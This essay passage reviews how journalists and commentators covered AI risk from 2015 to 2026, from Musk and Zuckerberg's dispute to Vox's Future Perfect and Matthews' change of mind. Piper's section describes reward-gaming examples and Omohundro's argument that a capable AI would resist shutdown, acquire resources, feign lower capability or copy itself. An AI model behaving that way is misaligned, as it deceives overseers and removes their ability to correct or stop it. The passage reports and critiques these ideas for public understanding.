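The economists' confidence depended on a view of computers that Autor (2015) set out in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs*. He argued that computers replace people in routine tasks that can be reduced to explicit rules, and make people more valuable at the remaining tasks, which require problem-solving, adaptability and creativity. This describes conventional software well, but AlphaGo was an early sign that it would not describe machine learning. Language models have since made the boundary between the two kinds of task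 much harder to defend, because they write and program without anyone having spelled out how.

The United States still did not have mass unemployment in late 2026, but Autor now takes the possibility seriously. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes two possible futures. In one, new kinds of work replace the old, and the difficulty is helping people adapt as the value of their skills changes quickly. In the other, human expertise loses its economic value as machines become cheaper and more capable, and democracies have to stay stable without a labour market that spreads income widely. Yglesias had relied on public policy to turn a shortage of work into leisure, but in the second future policy would also have to replace most people's wages.

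### Musk, Zuckerberg and Recode

Elon Musk, who had been on the AI panel that Matthews watched in 2015, warned a meeting of US state governors in Rhode Island about AI on 15 July 2017. Morris (2017) reported in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* that Musk told them he had access to the most advanced AI and that people should be really concerned about it. He wanted the government to step in quickly to oversee the technology. WBUR (2017) quoted him as calling AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization".

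Eight days later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, took viewers' questions on a live video, and one viewer asked about Musk's views. Without naming Musk, Zuckerberg called such fears "pretty irresponsible" (Samuelson 2017, *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*). *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up 'Doomsday Scenarios'* (Lui 2017) described the reply as scorching. On 25 July Musk responded on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". That evening Zuckerberg posted about what he hoped AI would do for healthcare and self-driving cars, which *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* (Vanian 2017) treated as a second round of the dispute.

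Neither man gave much of an argument. Zuckerberg's examples, better medical care and safer cars, are good reasons to develop AI, but they don't show whether people could control a system far more capable than themselves. Musk asked the governors to rely on what he had seen in private, which they could not check. He also complained that people would not react until they saw "robots going down the street killing people", because the danger seemed so ethereal. That might explain why the public would ignore a real danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is real.

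Searches found no Vox article on the Musk–Zuckerberg exchange, though Vox may have published one. Vox's parent company, Vox Media, also owned Recode, a technology news site that it bought in 2015 and ran separately. In November 2018, Axios' *Recode is moving to Vox.com* (2018) reported that the site would move to Vox's web address. By May 2019, according to Deighton's *Vox Media integrates Recode with flagship brand, four years after purchase* (2019), Vox's website was to hold all of Recode's content. A July 2017 article that now appears on vox.com may therefore come from Recode, which had its own reporters at the time, in which case it would not show how Vox itself treated the dispute.

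Recode followed the story, and WBUR interviewed its senior editor for policy and politics, Tony Romm, about Musk's speech. On 17 July Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher, tweeted a link with the comment "One word: sigh," tagging Recode and Musk. eTeknix's *Musk: Zuckerberg Doesn't Get AI* (2017) recounts that Domingos had told Wired that researchers had tried, without success, to teach Musk the difference between real and imaginary dangers.

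The Verge, another Vox Media site, sided with Domingos. In *Elon Musk dismisses Mark Zuckerberg's understanding of AI threat as 'limited'*, it asked whether both men were missing the point and wrote that Musk's warning "doesn't hold much water within the AI community". That claim was too sweeping, because Stuart Russell, the co-author of the standard AI textbook, had appeared on the same 2015 panel as Musk and shared his concern. Sean Illing took a better approach for Vox in 2017 by asking a number of researchers what they thought.

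## From the 2017 survey of experts to the 2018 explainer on AI risk

For *How worried should we be about artificial intelligence?* (March 2017), Illing put the title question to 17 people, a mix of AI experts, computer engineers, roboticists, physicists and social scientists. The article came out four months before Musk and Zuckerberg argued about AI in public.

### Seventeen answers to one question

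Illing sorted the dangers by whether they came from weak AI, strong AI or superintelligence. Weak AI can already replace some workers or help a government watch its citizens. Strong AI could compete with people for nearly all intellectual work. The fear that people might lose control altogether is mostly about superintelligence. The distinction is useful because someone can be relaxed about one kind of AI and very worried about another.

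Andy Nealen, a computer scientist at New York University, told Illing he was concerned about "the growing pains associated with technological progress" but much more excited than anxious. The article's subtitle was less optimistic: "We should take seriously the possibility that things could go radically wrong." The panel also included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, who is known for comparing fear of killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

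A panel like this can show the range of opinion and some of the reasons behind it, but not how common each opinion is, because the journalist chose whom to ask. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander had already complained that articles on the subject kept quoting the same few sceptical researchers, including Ng.

Two months after Illing's article, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a survey that avoided this problem. The researchers contacted everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and about a fifth replied. The respondents expected AI to beat people at translation by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026, but they disagreed widely about much else. People with strong views may have been more likely to reply, but the survey is still much better evidence of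 what the field thinks than the views of 17 people from several fields.

The survey also had separate questions about how soon advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. As Slate Star Codex pointed out, past research had found only a modest correlation between people's views on the two. A person may think strong AI is a century away and still want to start preparing now, and Illing's single question gave no way to tell that person from someone who expects trouble soon.

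Neither a panel nor a survey tests the argument itself. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe had made this point in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They were answering Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had polled his colleagues and thought the results refuted Bostrom. They replied that Bostrom's book had been influential because of its reasoning, which Etzioni had not addressed.

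### Caplan's answer and Sumner's reply

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave the answer that drew the most detailed reply. He told Illing that AI is no scarier than the people behind it because, "like domesticated animals", it is designed to serve its creators' interests. He said AI in North Korean hands would be frightening in the way North Korean missiles are, but scenarios in which AI turns on mankind "are just paranoid".

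Scott Sumner, a fellow economist, replied on Econlib that the people behind AI might be frightening enough. Governments control missiles, and the threat of retaliation deters even very bad governments. That threat would not deter someone like the Unabomber, the terrorist who thought the Industrial Revolution was a mistake, if he were willing to die to save the natural world from humanity. Sumner asked whether Caplan wanted to restrict AI to governments or assumed it would never be powerful enough to be a weapon of mass destruction.

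Sumner's reply is good, because the missile comparison is reassuring only if few people have the technology, and software is far easier to copy than a missile. But he barely addressed Caplan's other claim, that AI would not turn on its makers, which is the one that matters for Bostrom's argument.

Caplan had discussed that claim with Yudkowsky a year earlier. Yudkowsky listed the statements behind his fear of AI and asked which of them Caplan denied. Caplan (2016) reprinted the list. One statement was that intelligence can serve any goal, so AIs are not automatically nice. Caplan agreed that they are not. His answer to Illing therefore depends on developers succeeding in making AI serve them, while "designed to serve" describes only their intention. A reader of Sumner's post suggested testing the belief that programs reliably do what their programmers want by banning every AI researcher from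 programming after a first bug, which would soon leave none.

The comparison with domesticated animals doesn't support Caplan's argument much either. Breeders needed many generations to produce docile cattle, and bulls still kill farmers. People control farm animals largely because people are smarter, an advantage they would not have over a superintelligence.

Caplan had also bet money on his view, in a wager with Yudkowsky that he announced in January 2017 (Caplan, 2017). Because Yudkowsky could not collect after the end of the world, Caplan paid him $100 upfront. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if rogue AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. If Caplan wins, he will earn about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone who could earn 2% elsewhere would gain on average from these terms as long as the risk was below about 35%. Accepting the bet therefore took much less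 confidence than calling the whole idea paranoid.

Caplan's later scepticism has been more about speed. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, a wager that runs to the end of 2044, he compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. He could be right about speed even if AI eventually becomes dangerous.

Looking at the panel as a whole, Sumner also worried that a journalist could list many very clever people who were unafraid of AI and many others who thought it an existential threat. Economists are similarly divided over the minimum wage, which he took to mean that they don't know who is right. He would not feel reassured about AI until Stephen Hawking, Musk, Bill Gates and Bostrom did.

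One reader objected that these were a physicist, two technologists and a philosopher, none of whom had worked extensively on AI. Sumner answered that the calm of people in the field did not reassure him, because he would expect them to be calm even if there were hidden dangers.

Sumner was right that a reader who can't judge the arguments has no grounds for treating the risk as zero. But an editor who wants a lively article can find 17 people who disagree about almost anything, so disagreement on a panel is weak evidence that the field is divided. He also applied an uneven standard, giving weight to outsiders' fear but almost none to researchers' calm.

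### The launch of Future Perfect

Vox had published several of its earlier articles on AI in response to news, such as a book, a conference or a Go match. Future Perfect, which launched on 15 October 2018, gave its writers a reason to cover AI risk even without a news event.

The Rockefeller Foundation funded the launch with a 14-month grant of $380,000, according to Nieman Lab's *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018). Matthews led the section with Elbert Ventura, Vox's senior policy editor. Abby Higgins and Kelsey Piper joined Matthews as writers, and Byrd Pinkerton produced a weekly podcast. Matthews said the idea came from a sense that some subjects with large effects on people, such as animal welfare, got too little coverage.

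In *Future Perfect*, a talk she gave a year after the launch, Piper traced the idea to an old argument at the Washington Post, where Matthews and Ezra Klein used to cover Senate procedure. Matthews would ask whether any of it was important, and Klein would answer that if they covered what was important, "we'd never write about anything but malaria". The grant let them step back from the news cycle.

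There is little sign that Rockefeller was paying for articles about AI. Its spokesman talked about lifting people out of poverty, and the launch-day pieces that Nieman Lab listed were an interview with Bill Gates, an analysis of extreme poverty and an article on epidemics.

The writers' own commitment to effective altruism is a better reason for caution. Piper said that she, Matthews and Klein were all effective altruists. She also said that they did not want to be an outlet for the movement's organisations, and that they would cover it in detail if GiveWell turned out to be fraudulently buying yachts. Matthews wrote in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that he doubted readers outside the movement would trust a book by him about it, because he belonged to it, gave money through it and had many friends in it.

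Future Perfect later received money from within effective altruism. A 2022 Vox article, which REDEF excerpted, disclosed a project grant from the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who was then one of the movement's largest donors. Its ties to the movement don't make Future Perfect's articles about AI wrong, but they do mean that its writers started out closer to one side of the argument than Illing's panel had been.

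### Piper's nine questions

Piper published *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* on 21 December 2018, two months after Future Perfect launched. She posed nine questions and answered them herself, while Illing had asked many people a single question. She began with what AI is, then asked whether a computer could be as smart as a person, how AI could wipe people out and why nobody could just switch it off.

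Her argument starts from the gap between what developers tell a system to do and what they want. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, had collected examples. In one, researchers wanted simulated creatures to learn to jump, and measured jumping by how far the creatures' feet rose off the ground. The creatures instead grew into tall poles and did flips. In another, a program playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* raised its score by exploiting a bug that made a key reappear.

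Piper then used an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro to explain why a more capable system with the wrong goal would be dangerous. A chess-playing AI takes pieces because doing so helps it win. If it could see that more computing power would also help, it would try to get more. If it noticed someone about to turn it off and could prevent that, it would, because it can't win once it is off. Nobody would need to program these aims into it, because they are useful for almost any goal.

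An AI that foresaw its own shutdown might give reassuring answers, pretend to be less capable than it was, or send copies of itself to other computers. Piper added that even if some developers learned how to prevent this, everyone's safety would still depend on the least cautious one.

Piper understated the gap between Krakovna's examples and Omohundro's argument. She wrote that AI systems already preserve themselves and gather resources, in the form of "weird glitches in games". The glitches show systems exploiting badly chosen goals, which is an important part of the case and directly answers Caplan, but they don't show a system protecting itself. A real chess program considers only legal chess moves, so it can't plan to stop someone from switching it off. Omohundro's argument applies to systems that can plan in the wider world and understand that they are part of it, so in 2018 it was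 a prediction about future AI.

Piper did not claim to know when such a system would arrive. She argued that a lack of computing power had held AI back for most of its history, that the cost of computing was falling about tenfold every ten years, and that many methods that had seemed useless worked once researchers could run them on a larger scale. She also quoted Russell's reminder that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours after Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy. The example is a fair warning against confident denial, but it would apply equally to any technology that experts dismiss, including those that never work.

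Piper drew on published work rather than short replies to a reporter, so readers could follow a disagreement through several steps. She included sceptics such as Etzioni and Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist. LeCun thought an AI uprising very unlikely and very distant, but agreed that people should "design precautionary measures". Piper concluded that the two sides were closer than they seemed. Both agreed that someone should study the problem, but a person could accept that while thinking the danger tiny.

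Illing's format left readers to choose among 17 opinions, whereas Piper concluded that the danger was serious enough to work on and that hardly anyone was doing so. She cited an estimate that about 50 people in the world worked full time on technical AI safety, and a paper's finding that public policy on strong AI could be said not to exist.

The opening originally said that many AI researchers believed careless use of advanced AI "could end all life on earth". In a later version, Piper wrote that it could "permanently cut off human civilization from a good future". The new wording is better because an AI that killed every human might leave bacteria alive, and not every existential risk involves killing everyone.

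About ten weeks after the explainer, Piper reviewed two books that were like much longer versions of Illing's article. One of them, *Possible Minds*, collected 25 thinkers' views on the subject, according to the review's opening, reprinted in Edge's *How will AI change our lives?* (2019). In a passage that Mind Matters (2019) quoted, she wrote that experts' estimates of when general AI would arrive ranged from 20 years to two centuries, and that they disagreed about almost everything else, "even basic definitions".

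Piper was unsure whether publicity would help. In her talk she described a simple story about AI, in which technology companies will do something stupid unless governments regulate them first. She contrasted it with a harder one, in which anyone who builds advanced AI, including a government or a charity, will run into technical problems that even cautious rules may not solve. She worried that popular articles might persuade millions of people of the simple story when they needed to understand the harder one. Her explainer mostly avoids this because its main examples are technical failures rather than corporate misconduct.

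### How Matthews changed his mind

Matthews left the 2015 conference afraid that AI was distracting effective altruists from poverty and animal welfare. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong.

Matthews named three people he remembered meeting there. Chris Olah, then at Google, went on to help found the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks, and co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell, then a philosophy student, became responsible for the personality of Anthropic's model Claude. Buck Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal, founded the AI safety group Redwood Research. Matthews had thought a career in AI was a bad bet, but it turned out better than he could have imagined.

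He traced his mistake to two habits of thought. He had assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be responding to it, but they turned out to be worse at prediction, or less interested in prediction, than he had thought. He also disliked anything that sounded like futurism. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but a machine that could outsmart people required too many leaps of imagination.

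Matthews thought his error was dismissing the possibility that AI would matter enormously, not failing to share the estimates of the people he praised, who disagreed with one another about how dangerous AI was. He did not retract everything. He still considers long-range speculation unreliable. His objection to multiplying a tiny probability by a vast number of future lives also still stands, because progress in AI has no bearing on whether that reasoning is sound.

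Matthews had left journalism by the time he wrote the essay. In December 2025 he joined Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work that had been called Open Philanthropy until the previous month. He works in a different part of the organisation, which lists him as an associate program officer for its $120 million Abundance and Growth Fund. It says the fund's work includes housing, energy, clinical trials and scientific research.

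The move is no evidence that his earlier articles were insincere. He took the job ten years after the conference report, which criticised the growing attention to AI risk. The job is more relevant to the 2026 essay, which praises a field his employer funds, although he mentions the connection and gives reasons that readers can check.

*Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, a reply to the essay, agreed that Matthews had been wrong in 2015 but argued that being right can sometimes do more harm than being wrong, and compared the situation to that of scientists who study viruses. People who worried early about powerful AI helped found companies that now build it, including Anthropic. Matthews had warned in 2015 that work on the problem might bring the disaster closer. He later changed his mind about the importance of AI, but that does not address his warning.
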